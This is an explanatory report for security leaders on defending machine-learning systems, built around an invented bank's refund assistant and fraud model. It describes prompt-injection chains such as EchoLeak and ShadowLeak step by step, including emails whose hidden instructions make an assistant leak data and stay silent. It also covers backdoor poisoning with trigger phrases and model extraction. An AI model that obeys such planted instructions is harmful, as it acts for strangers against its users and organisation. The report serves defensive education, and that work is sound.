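# Machine-learning security for CISOs and blue teams: why defenders underestimate AI-specific risks and what education and tooling can change

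## What do security teams defend, and what does machine learning add?

Machine-learning security means protecting machine-learning systems against people who try to mislead, misuse, copy or disable them. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Its developer collects past records, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit those records well enough to be useful on new ones. Some models score things, such as card payments. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, take in text and produce text. Organisations now use both kinds in daily business, and the team that already defends the laptops, servers and payment systems usually has to defend the models too.

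The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for that work. The CISO sets security policy, decides which risks are worth spending money to reduce, and explains the remaining risks to the board. The blue team watches for attacks on its own organisation and responds to them. Most of its members work in a security operations centre (SOC). According to MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American non-profit research company, the SOC most often reports to the CISO or to the chief information officer, who runs the organisation's computing. A SOC relies on data about what computers are doing, and MITRE notes that most organisations produce more of it than a SOC can process. Someone therefore has to choose which data to collect, and defenders can't consult the rest when an attack comes.

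### One alert, from log to containment

This report uses an invented bank as its example throughout. At 17:40 a payments clerk logs in from her branch. At 18:25 the same account logs in from a network 7,000 kilometres away. The bank's login server records the account, time, network address and result of each login in its log. Both entries go to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the organisation and runs detection rules over them.

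A detection rule is a condition, written in advance, that raises an alert whenever logged data meets it. The rule in this case divides the distance between two logins by the time between them and raises an alert if the result exceeds 900 kilometres an hour, about the speed of an airliner. Seven thousand kilometres in 45 minutes is more than 9,000 kilometres an hour, so an alert appears in an analyst's queue.

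The analyst first looks for an innocent explanation. Software that routes a laptop's traffic through another country would produce the same two lines, but she finds none. She discovers that four minutes after the second login, somebody set the clerk's mailbox to forward every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address. She telephones the clerk, who remembers following a link in an email and typing her password into the page it opened. The analyst declares an incident and contains it by disabling the account, ending its open sessions and deleting the forwarding rule. Over the next days, the team looks for other staff who received the same email, gives the clerk a new password, and requires payments staff to confirm each login on a second device.

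The vocabulary for this comes largely from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, so both logins were events. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. An incident, in the legal definition that the guide adopts, actually or imminently endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or breaks (or threatens to break) a law or security policy. Analysts spend most of their day deciding whether events are incidents.

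The incident cycle is the sequence of work around such a decision. The 2012 edition of the guide drew it as a loop: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that informed the next round of preparation. The loop suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues spread the work over six continuing functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and recommend sharing lessons as soon as anyone learns them. They also include more people in the work. The owner of an affected system advises on what to restore first, senior leaders may have to decide whether to shut down a critical service, and outside suppliers often do part of the work under contract.

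A control is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. Confirming logins on a second device is a preventive control, the airliner rule is detective, and disabling the account is corrective. A compensating control stands in for a better measure that is unavailable, as when a bank disconnects an old machine from the internet because nobody can update its software any more.

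### The bank's two models, and three meanings of "AI security"

The bank also runs two machine-learning systems. One is a customer-service assistant built on a hosted language model, which an outside company trains and runs on its own servers. The bank sends the model text over the internet. The assistant reads the bank's help pages and customers' emails, can issue refunds of up to $200, and handles 200,000 messages a day. That is too many for people to check by hand. At ten seconds each, one day's messages would take about 556 hours, or the full shifts of about seventy staff. Because the assistant holds credentials for the refund system and chooses its own steps, it is an AI agent, though a limited one.

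The other system is a card-fraud model that the bank's own data scientists trained on past payments. It scores each new payment, and the bank declines those that score too high.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's standard reference on attacks of this kind, treats predictive AI, such as the fraud model, separately from generative AI, such as the assistant, because the two face partly different attacks. It adds that predictive systems still made up most industrial use at the time of writing. A security programme that covers only chatbots would miss the fraud model.

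If the bank's CISO tells the board that she is "investing in AI security", she could mean any of several things. A preliminary NIST draft of December 2025 sorts them out. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, use the keywords Defend, Thwart and Secure:

- Using AI for defence (Defend). The SOC buys a model that sorts alerts and puts the serious ones at the top of the queue.
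- Defending against attackers who use AI (Thwart). A criminal has a language model write the email that fooled the clerk, in flawless prose and in a thousand variants.
- Security of AI (Secure). Somebody tries to trick the assistant into paying refunds, or to teach the fraud model to let stolen cards through.

The subject here is the security of AI. Cuthill, quoted in the trade publication Utility Dive, explained the split by saying that AI "is entering organizations' awareness in different ways". Keeping the meanings apart matters in practice because money spent on one may do nothing for another. For example, an excellent alert-sorting model does not make the refund assistant any less exposed.

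They partly overlap. The alert-sorting model is also a machine-learning system that somebody can attack, for instance by planting misleading text in the logs it reads. The fraud model is itself a defensive tool, though against thieves rather than hackers, and it still needs protection.

### What there is to protect

An AI asset is anything an AI system depends on that an attacker can target. The model is only one such thing. Megas and colleagues list models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data. A finer list comes from Lenny Zeltser, in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, which presents the AI Defense Matrix, a planning grid that he wrote with the security executive Sounil Yu. It has eight classes of asset, and a class earns its place only if it needs some defence beyond what ordinary cybersecurity already supplies. The grid leaves each organisation to name the owners. With a few classes merged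 or split to fit the bank, the usual owners would be these:

| AI asset | What it consists of | Who usually builds it | Who usually runs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The records a model learned from, including any later top-up training | Assistant: the outside provider. Fraud model: the bank's data scientists | The same parties |
| Model | The weights, and saved earlier versions of them | Assistant: the outside provider. Fraud model: the bank's data scientists | Assistant: the provider. Fraud model: the bank's IT operations |
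| Standing prompt | The bank's written instructions to the assistant, which accompany every message | The product team for customer service | The same team |
| Run-time data | Customers' messages, retrieved help pages, conversation history, anything the assistant stores for later | Customers, the staff who write help pages, and anyone who sends an email | The bank's application team |
| Connecting software | The servers that run the fraud model, the search index over help pages, the code that turns the assistant's output into a refund | The bank's engineers, largely from outside packages | IT operations and a cloud company |
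| Agent credentials | The accounts, keys and permissions with which the assistant acts | The engineers who connect the refund system | The team that manages staff accounts |
| AI coding tools and their code | Assistants on engineers' computers, with their plug-ins, and the code they produce | Outside vendors build the tools; the engineers produce the code with them | Individual engineers |

The bank neither builds nor runs the language model behind its assistant, so its analysts cannot inspect the weights or the training data. If they find a flaw in the model, they can only report it to the provider or work around it. Nelson and colleagues wrote before the bank had its assistant, but their advice applies to it unchanged. They recommend that the contract state who does what in an incident, including how the parties share information and who may switch a service off.

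At run time, most software just stores or displays a customer's message, and the wording doesn't affect what the program does next. An assistant that answers questions and pays refunds has to act on the wording, so people the bank has never met help determine what the assistant does.

### What changes when the target is a model

The clerk's case was easy to handle in two respects. Whoever wrote the airliner rule could state in advance what an impossible journey looks like, and disabling the account shut the intruder out. Models weaken both advantages. A model gives statistical answers and is sometimes wrong even when no one is attacking it. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that this makes it hard for a defender who sees strange behaviour to tell an attack from an unfamiliar input. A run of unusual card payments may come from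 a thief probing the fraud model or from a customer on her first trip to Japan. Models are also harder to repair. Megas and colleagues observe that some weaknesses are in the model or its training data, where a software update cannot simply remove them.

Conventional security flaws still matter in systems that use machine learning. Evtimov and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, examined deployed systems with millions of users and had full access to their internals. The vulnerabilities they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and they judged crude attacks more likely in practice than the mathematically refined ones common in the research literature. They also note that unpredictable bugs and programs too large to read are old problems in security. Their study is from 2020 and predates assistants that pay refunds,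 but its main point still applies to the bank, where a thief who steals an engineer's password to the refund system doesn't need to fool a model.

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) usefully count an ordinary software flaw as a language-model problem only where the model changes the attacker's route or the damage. For example, SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The survey includes it when a language model writes the database commands from a customer's sentence, or when text from an untrusted database reaches the model.

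Only adversarial machine learning, the attacks that exploit how a model learns or behaves, remains inside that boundary. The names below are used throughout the field.

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a finished model misjudges it, without changing the model. A thief with a stolen card might split one $900 purchase into small payments at shops the cardholder often uses, to keep the fraud score under the bank's limit.

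*Poisoning* means changing the training data, or the reference text a system stores and consults, so that the model later misbehaves. For example, criminals could open their own cards, make purchases in a pattern they plan to use for theft, and never dispute them, so that the model learns in its next round of training to treat the pattern as honest spending. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for interference with training, but Natanzi and Tang also apply it to tampering with help pages, stored memory and tool descriptions. This report uses the wider sense.

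Poisoning can create a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only when a secret trigger is present. The fraud model might work normally except that it always passes payments to one merchant for amounts ending in 37 cents. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because nobody would think to include the trigger.

*Model extraction* means copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times. A gang that makes thousands of small card payments and notes which ones the bank declines can train an imitation of the fraud model, then practise evading the imitation without alerting the bank. The definition in Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks that recover details of a model's design or weights.

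In *inference of training data*, an attacker learns about the records used to train a model. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was among them, for example whether a named customer's payments were in the bank's fraud files. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a generative model to reproduce passages it was trained on.

In a *direct prompt injection* attack, the user types text that the language model follows as an instruction when it should treat it as a customer's words. For example, a customer might write in a bank's chat that the refund policy changed this morning and that the assistant must now pay $200 to anyone who asks. The attack can work because the model receives the bank's standing prompt and the customer's words as one continuous text.

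In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker puts the instruction in something the model reads while working, such as a document, a web page or an email. A fraudulent shop could send a customer a receipt with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any assistant to refund the purchase to a different card. The customer never sees the instruction and forwards the receipt to the bank with a question about delivery.

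Both kinds of injection are easy to confuse with *jailbreaking*, which Natanzi and Tang describe as getting a model to break its safety policies, for instance to produce instructions for a weapon. A jailbreak may use prompt injection, but an injected refund request need not break any safety policy, since paying refunds is the assistant's job. The harm depends on what the assistant can access. The same white-on-white sentence would do little harm to a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, but a thousand successful copies would cost this bank up to $200,000.

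The attacks also require different levels of access. Any customer can try direct injection, and anyone with a card can try evasion. Planting a backdoor requires influence over the training data or the training process, which suggests an insider, a supplier, or a very patient outsider. Natanzi and Tang warn against treating these categories as separate, since a realistic attacker may combine them, for example by starting as an ordinary user, planting text on a public page, waiting for the system to retrieve it, and using the agent's resulting actions to gain further access.

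## Which existing security controls work for AI systems, and which do not?

An attacker who combines techniques in this way still has to get past the controls the bank bought before it had any models. Walls, McMullen and D'Hoinne (2025), analysts at Gartner, argue in *CISO Edge* that most AI cybersecurity risks do not need a new set of controls, and that CISOs should extend their existing governance and keep AI-specific procedures to a minimum.

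Their claim covers many different controls, which are best examined one at a time. Every control depends on an assumption about how systems behave or how attackers reach them. If that assumption holds for an AI system, the control works as before. Otherwise, the control usually keeps running without any error message, and the bank may not notice that it has lost the protection.

### Access management, segmentation and patching

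Access management controls what each account may do, on the assumption that a request from an account reflects what its holder wants. A stolen password breaks that assumption, which is why the team had to disable the clerk's account. With the assistant, the assumption can fail without any theft. If a stranger's text leads the assistant to request a refund, the refund system receives a valid request from the right account and pays. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges gets it to use its own privileges for them.

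The usual answer is least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions its work requires. In draft guidance on predictive models, NIST (2026) applies this rule to machine accounts as well as people. It suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the query service and the monitoring software, and limits service accounts to particular datasets. The bank can do all of this for its fraud model with its existing account system.

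The assistant's permissions should also depend on what it is reading. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under that rule, the bank's assistant would lose its power to pay refunds as soon as it opened a shop's receipt. This is safe but awkward, since customers mostly send receipts because they want refunds. The bank could instead have a separate model with no credentials read the receipt and return only a date, an amount and an order number, which ordinary code can check against the bank's records.

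In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha (2026) points out that retrieval may also return documents the user has no right to see if the search index isn't linked to the organisation's permissions. A bank customer might then get an answer drawn from the bank's internal fraud procedures. The familiar remedy is to check each user's right to see each document.

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them. It works when an attacker needs a connection that the defender can block, as with the servers behind the fraud model, which only the payment system and a few engineers need to reach. It doesn't keep injected instructions away from the assistant, because the assistant's job is to take in text from outside and send requests inside, and the bank deliberately allows those connections. Segmentation still limits how far the damage spreads,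 for example by letting the assistant connect to the refund system but not to payroll.

Patching works when a flaw sits in particular lines of code that the supplier can correct, as is the case for most of the software around a model. For example, *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz et al., 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, describes how a bug in an open-source component made ChatGPT leak users' names, email addresses and payment details. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 such flaws across 11 software frameworks, each of which could let an outsider run programs on the machine.

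A patch cannot remove behaviour that a model learned in training. If the fraud model has learned to treat a thief's spending pattern as legitimate, the data scientists have to retrain it. They then have to test it again from the start because, as NIST warns, even minor configuration changes can significantly alter what a predictive model does. When the assistant's provider retrains its model, the bank has to accept any other changes in the new version.

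### Malware scanning, and model files that run code

A malware scanner looks for dangerous code, either by comparing files with known malicious code or by watching what programs do when they run. Some model files contain code as well as weights, and the program that opens the file runs that code, though people tend to think of a model file as just data, a very long list of weights.

Suppose one of the bank's data scientists downloads a free fraud model to compare with the bank's own. When she opens the file on her laptop, code inside it runs with her permissions, copies her access keys for the fraud database, and sends them to whoever uploaded the model.

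Ordinary security controls are enough to stop this attack if someone applies them, because it does not depend on how a model learns or behaves. Natanzi and Tang list malicious loaders and unsafe model code among supply-chain risks. They recommend digital signatures, which let a user confirm who made a file and that nobody has altered it since; loading the file in a sandbox, or isolated environment; and scanning the software it depends on. Gartner (2026), in a press release from its June security conference, also recommends having staff take outside models only from a curated repository. The data scientist could also have opened the file on a machine with no keys and no internet connection, or chosen a format that can store only numbers.

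Many organisations don't do this. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* warns that ready-made models may contain hidden vulnerabilities or malicious code, and that most organisations will acquire and run language models with little or no means of determining the risk. This is good evidence for Walls and colleagues, since the bank already owns the right tools and only has to use them on a new kind of file. However, a clean scan shows only that the scanner found no malicious code in the file. It doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of weights, and weights that pass one merchant's payments look like any other numbers.

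### Input filtering, and why prompt injection has no parameterised query

Input filtering rejects dangerous input before a program acts on it, so someone must be able to describe in advance what dangerous input looks like. The bank can partly do this for the fraud model by requiring that an amount is a number and that a merchant code exists. These checks don't stop evasion, because every field in the thief's small payments is valid.

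Text is harder, and SQL injection shows why. A customer types a surname into a search box, and a careless program pastes it into a database command. If the "surname" contains the punctuation that ends one command and starts another, the database runs the second command too. The lasting fix was the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database has already parsed the command when it fills in the blank, so it treats whatever goes there as a surname, regardless of punctuation.

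A language model has no such blank. When a customer forwards the fraudulent receipt with white-on-white text, the bank's software joins the standing prompt, the conversation and the receipt into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it, and repeats. Both the bank's instruction to pay refunds only to the original card and the shop's instruction to pay a different one influence that calculation. If the model follows the shop's instruction, it outputs a refund request, which the connecting software sends on. The software can label the receipt as untrusted, but the label is only more text in the same sequence and doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore the shop's instruction.

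David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixable in the way SQL injection is. He thinks comparing the two is dangerous because people with web security experience hear "injection" and assume a cure exists. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful.

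His argument is about current language models, and he grants that defences can lower the odds of a successful injection. Developers can train a model to give the standing prompt priority over anything in an email, and Microsoft found that marking outside text as data makes injection harder. He is more sceptical of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Reducing the odds is worthwhile, but the bank handles 200,000 messages a day. If criminals send 1,000 poisoned receipts and the defences stop 99 per cent, ten still succeed, and the criminals can study those ten.

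NIST's draft, which covers predictive models, recommends that software check incoming data for system commands, much as it would for SQL injection. These commands target the software around the model and have a fixed grammar, so a program can recognise them. It can't recognise plain-English instructions to a language model in the same way, because they have no fixed grammar.

The bank can put fixed rules after the model. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code that constrain what the system may do, whatever the model outputs. For instance, the refund software could be limited to refunding the card used for the purchase, up to the purchase price and once per order. The model might still follow the shop's instruction, but the refund system would reject the request. This protects refunds as firmly as a parameterised query protects a database, but it doesn't protect tasks that have no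 such rule, such as telling a customer honestly whether a shop is safe.

### Data-loss prevention and model extraction

Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing data for sensitive content, such as card numbers in an email, and blocks it. This depends on the software recognising the data and on the data passing a point the organisation monitors. A language model can make the data harder to recognise by summarising, translating or encoding it.

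Data may also leave from the AI provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. An email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive messages in the inbox and visit a web address containing the data. Because the visit came from the provider's servers, the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might show no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, the provider fixed it in early August, and there is no evidence of real victims.

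In a March forecast, Gartner (2026) describes security leaders extending data-loss prevention to data flows triggered by generative AI and agents. This helps with flows the organisation can see. But in a case like ShadowLeak, the bank's main decision comes earlier, when it chooses which mailboxes to connect to an outside service.

Model extraction is an unusual kind of data loss because the model itself leaks, and it leaks through normal use. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bank's fraud score depends only on the kind of shop, the hour and the amount. For each combination of shop and hour, the bank declines payments above a whole-dollar limit somewhere between $1 and $256. A gang tries $128. If the bank approves, the gang tries $192 next, and if it declines, $64. Each answer halves the range, so eight payments find the limit. Mapping 50 combinations takes 400 payments, which is four per card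 if the gang spreads them over 100 cards.

An analyst who looks at any one of these payments sees only a completed or failed purchase. The evidence appears only when all 400 are viewed together, and the gang has made them look unrelated. A real fraud model uses much more information, so a real gang would train its own model to imitate it instead of finding each limit by hand. It would still be collecting answers that the bank gives to everyone.

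Natanzi and Tang suggest limiting queries, looking for unusual patterns of use, and adding some randomness to the system's responses. Query limits rely on each attacker using only one account. Randomness in a fraud model would mean occasionally declining honest customers for no reason. NIST's draft covers the problem under an existing control, "Prevent Exfiltration", under which organisations should stop details of the model and its training data from escaping "as a function of application usage". That is the right aim, but the bank can't withhold the approvals and refusals that leak the model, because they are the service it provides.

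### Code review, supplier assurance, backups and poisoning

Code review depends on a colleague being able to read how a system will behave. That is possible for the code that turns the assistant's output into a refund, but not for the model's weights. Anyone can read the standing prompt, but nobody can tell for certain what the model will do with it, so reviewers need to run tests as well. Dehghantanha suggests treating the model as an untrusted code generator and validating its output before anything executes it. Programs that the bank's engineers write with AI coding tools need the same validation, and a colleague can review them in the usual way.

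Supplier assurance is the set of contracts, questionnaires and certificates the bank uses to check what it buys. It assumes that suppliers know what is in their products, but a company that trains a language model on public web text knows only roughly what is in the model.

The risk from poisoned training data depends on how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Researchers used to express this as a percentage of the training data, which was reassuring because even a small percentage of an enormous collection is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They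 mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each made up of normal text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

The researchers tested whether a model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and the researchers counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

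The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. An earlier experiment assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 per cent, which at this scale would be roughly 155,000 documents. Even if a provider correctly assures the bank that 99.99 per cent of its training text comes from trustworthy sources, the other 0.01 per cent could hold about 15,000 documents of that length, some sixty times as many as the attack needed.

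Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. They trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result. This experiment may be more relevant to a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own chat records.

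The study undermines the idea that size alone protects a model, but its findings are limited. Gibberish is a nuisance, and nobody has shown that 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as approving refunds for one shop. The pretraining experiments stopped before the safety training that commercial models go through, so it is unclear whether the backdoor would survive it. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the provider's filters. The fraud model isn't a language model, so the 250-document figure doesn't apply to it.

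Backups work when a clean copy exists and restoring it removes the problem. This is true of the bank's servers and the search index over its help pages. For a poisoned model, the copy must predate the poisoning. Suppose criminals began their innocent-looking card payments in March, the bank retrains every month and keeps the last six versions, and somebody notices in November. All six versions learned from the bad payments. Even an older copy would help only until the next retraining if the payments were still in the training data, so the bank needs to keep dated copies of the data alongside the models. A backup does very little against prompt injection, because the attack may change nothing that could be restored, and the same message will still work after a restore.

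### EchoLeak, control by control

EchoLeak was a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. The security company Aim Security discovered it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how a single email from an outsider could get past a whole series of controls:

1. **Email filtering.** The message was plain text with no malicious attachment, so there was nothing for a spam or malware filter to catch.
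2. **Injection detection.** Microsoft had a classifier that looked for instructions aimed at the assistant. The email read like a business request to a human colleague, and the classifier let it through.
3. **Access rights.** Later the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, all of which the employee was entitled to read. No permission check failed, because nobody exceeded their permissions.
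4. **Output filtering.** Following the email's instructions, Copilot put confidential data into a web address in its answer. A filter removed outside links written in the usual way but overlooked a less common notation.
5. **Browser restrictions.** The address belonged to an image, which the employee's screen would try to load automatically. The browser allowed images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft service, however, would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker.
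6. **The employee.** There was no link to click and no warning to ignore. The email had even told Copilot not to mention it.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May 2025. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them.

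EchoLeak exploited two conventional mistakes, an incomplete link filter and an overly permissive approved service. A good web-security tester looks for such mistakes, and correcting either one would have broken this attack chain. But the chain began when the AI system treated a stranger's sentence as an instruction, and correcting those mistakes would not prevent that. *Trust No AI* (2024) records an earlier flaw that a researcher found in the same product in February 2024. That attack also began with an email and ended with inbox data inside a link, though the employee had to click on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Security had a version of the attack that needed no click.

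### What carries over

Most controls turn out to work for some parts of an AI system and not for others, so the table divides each one.

| Control | Carries over | Carries over with changes | Has no equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access management | Separate accounts and least privilege | Fewer permissions while the assistant reads outsiders' text; rights checks on retrieved documents | A check on whose wishes a request expresses |
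| Network segmentation | Isolation of the fraud model's servers | Limits on which systems an agent can reach | A way to close the route that customers' messages must use |
| Patching | Frameworks, libraries and servers | Retraining and fresh tests in place of a patch | A fix that ends prompt injection as a class |
| Malware scanning | Code inside model files | Isolated loading of outside models | A dependable scan of weights for backdoors |
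| Input filtering | Format checks on payment data | Marking of outside text; fixed rules on what the assistant may do | A parameterised query for prompts |
| Data-loss prevention | Checks on email and uploads | Rules for AI data flows; logs from the provider | A way to block extraction through normal answers |
| Code review | Connecting software; code written with AI tools | Tests of behaviour alongside review of prompts | A readable account of what the weights do |
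| Supplier assurance | Contracts and lists of components | Questions about training data and how the provider filters it | Proof that web-scale training data are clean |
| Backups | Servers, files and search indexes | Dated copies of models together with their training data | A clean copy, where poisoning is older than every backup |

### How well Gartner's claim holds up

The best argument for Walls and colleagues is that most of the bank's work falls in the first two columns. NIST's draft gives them more precise support. It adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to predictive AI, and NIST told organisations in an announcement for the project that they "don't have to start from scratch". The draft works through 11 sample controls in detail. NIST adds advice on applying each one to models, and for one it also suggests how often to scan for vulnerabilities,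 but it doesn't rewrite any of the requirements. It lists nearly fifty more controls that it may include, all from the existing catalogue. One of them is differential privacy, a fairly specialised defence for machine learning that adds random noise to data so that nobody can pick out an individual's record.

EchoLeak fits the same argument, since Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to controls in SP 800-53, including input validation, least privilege and boundary protection. Walls and colleagues accept that dedicated AI governance is useful for setting up foundational controls, but they think it then gets in the way of effective security. This could happen at the bank if an AI committee keeps its own list of systems and its own incident forms, because the analyst who investigates a burst of odd refunds may not know that an assistant can issue them. Existing tools can also do more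 than people expect. ITPro's *Shadow AI can be a tool for AI innovation* reports a conference talk in which McMullen and a colleague recommended using web proxies and log systems, which most companies already have, to discover which AI tools employees use.

Walls and colleagues are right that the bank doesn't need a new heading in its policy documents, but their argument is weak on what counts as having a control. The input validation entry in SP 800-53 applies to a prompt as much as to a search box. An engineer can satisfy it for the search box with a parameterised query, but nobody knows how to satisfy it fully for a prompt, which leaves a serious gap for the engineer who has to build the system. Having the right headings is therefore little evidence that the measures under them work.

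NIST's draft also tests the claim only on predictive models, the easier half of the problem, where prompt injection hardly arises. NIST plans similar guidance for language-model assistants and agents, but had published only a concept paper and the predictive draft when it last updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, in October 2026. (The project had "Securing AI Systems" in its name until that month.) Of the 11 sample controls, only five belong to the standard set NIST expects organisations to have for a system of moderate importance. The other six, including the one against extraction, are old controls that many organisations would be adopting for the first time.

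Gartner's other statements suggest that it sees the gap too. In a spring 2025 survey of 302 security leaders, 67 per cent said that emerging generative-AI risks demanded significant changes to their approach (Gartner, 2025). Gartner analyst Akif Khan advised them to strengthen core controls and add targeted measures for each new kind of risk. By June 2026 Gartner ranked prompt injection and the compromise of AI applications among four critical threats in which attackers hold a significant advantage. Its analyst John Watts told security teams to expand "beyond traditional software protections". The specific advice was still largely familiar, including threat modelling, better data classification and tighter access, but it also covered newer measures such as tests for prompt injection and software that monitors a model as it runs. None of this contradicts the word "most" in the 2025 paper,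 but "most" refers to the number of risks, and a bank also has to consider how much each one could cost.

The remaining risks are mainly those in the table's last column: instructions hidden in text that a model has to read, faults in weights that nobody can inspect, and copying of the model through ordinary use. Evasion also remains a risk, because a thief's payments can pass every format check and still mislead the fraud model. The bank can reduce the likelihood of these risks and limit the damage, but somebody then has to decide whether to accept what remains. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The refund assistant can probably tolerate it if ordinary code restricts each refund to the original card and price, but an assistant that could send money to any account in response to an email probably could not.

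## Do security leaders underestimate the risk?

The CISO usually decides whether to accept such a risk, and she can only decide well if she knows roughly how large it is. A common complaint is that CISOs underestimate it. Supporting that claim requires evidence of both how large security leaders think the risk is and how often attackers succeed against AI systems.

The complaint also combines three different mistakes. The bank's CISO might not know that a forwarded receipt can carry instructions for the assistant. She might know about it but rank it well below stolen passwords and unpatched servers. Or she might take it seriously but believe that the bank's email filter already stops it. A briefing would correct the first mistake, but to correct the third, she would need to see a test message get past the filter.

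### How often attackers target AI systems

Nobody keeps a full count of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking them, includes case studies of individual attacks. These can't be used to calculate an attack rate, because nobody knows how many attacks went unrecorded or how many systems were not attacked. The available numbers therefore come from surveys.

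The most careful survey is old. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 people who work with machine learning, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists. They asked whether anybody had ever circumvented the participants' AI systems, and they asked the 24 people (17.3 per cent) who said yes what had happened.

Only five of the 24 described an attack on a model or its training, which is 3.6 per cent of the whole sample. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave no usable detail. Three of the five cases also look weak. Two were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and both participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third was a vague report of poisoning. In the other two cases, job applicants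 spammed a recruitment system to find out what it rewarded, and a partner company's employees who feared automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

In the study, 49.6 per cent of participants rated their chance of an attack in the next twelve months as low or very low, and 17.2 per cent rated it high or very high. The number of attacks the study counted does not clearly contradict the low ratings. However, only about a third of participants said they had any knowledge of security, so some attacks may have been missed. The study also predates AI assistants that read email and pay refunds.

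The best-known recent figure comes from IBM's yearly study of what data breaches cost, which the Ponemon Institute carries out. All 602 organisations in the 2026 study had suffered a data breach of some kind between March 2025 and February 2026, and more than 20 per cent of them had a breach that targeted AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). The figure was 13 per cent in the 2025 study, the first to cover the subject (IBM, 2025). If, say, one company in ten has a breach in a given year, the 2026 figure would be about 2 per cent of all companies. The rise from 13 per cent may partly reflect the spread of AI systems, which gave attackers more to aim at.

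Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure with a similar restriction. Pentera, which sells security testing, hired a research firm to survey 300 senior security and IT executives at US companies with 3,000 or more employees in December 2025. Of these, 225 said attackers had compromised their organisation in the past two years. Of those 225, about 40 (18 per cent) said the attack affected their AI systems.

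Other surveys report much higher figures. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, surveyed 536 security and IT staff, and 42 per cent said they had observed or experienced "adversarial attacks on AI models" (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). SANS listed that answer among techniques that attackers carry out with AI, such as deepfakes and AI-written phishing, so it is hard to know what respondents meant by it. A survey that the vendor Zenity commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that nearly half of organisations had experienced a security incident related to an AI agent. *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, a blog post by the vendor PointGuard AI, puts the figure at 65 per cent, citing another Alliance survey.

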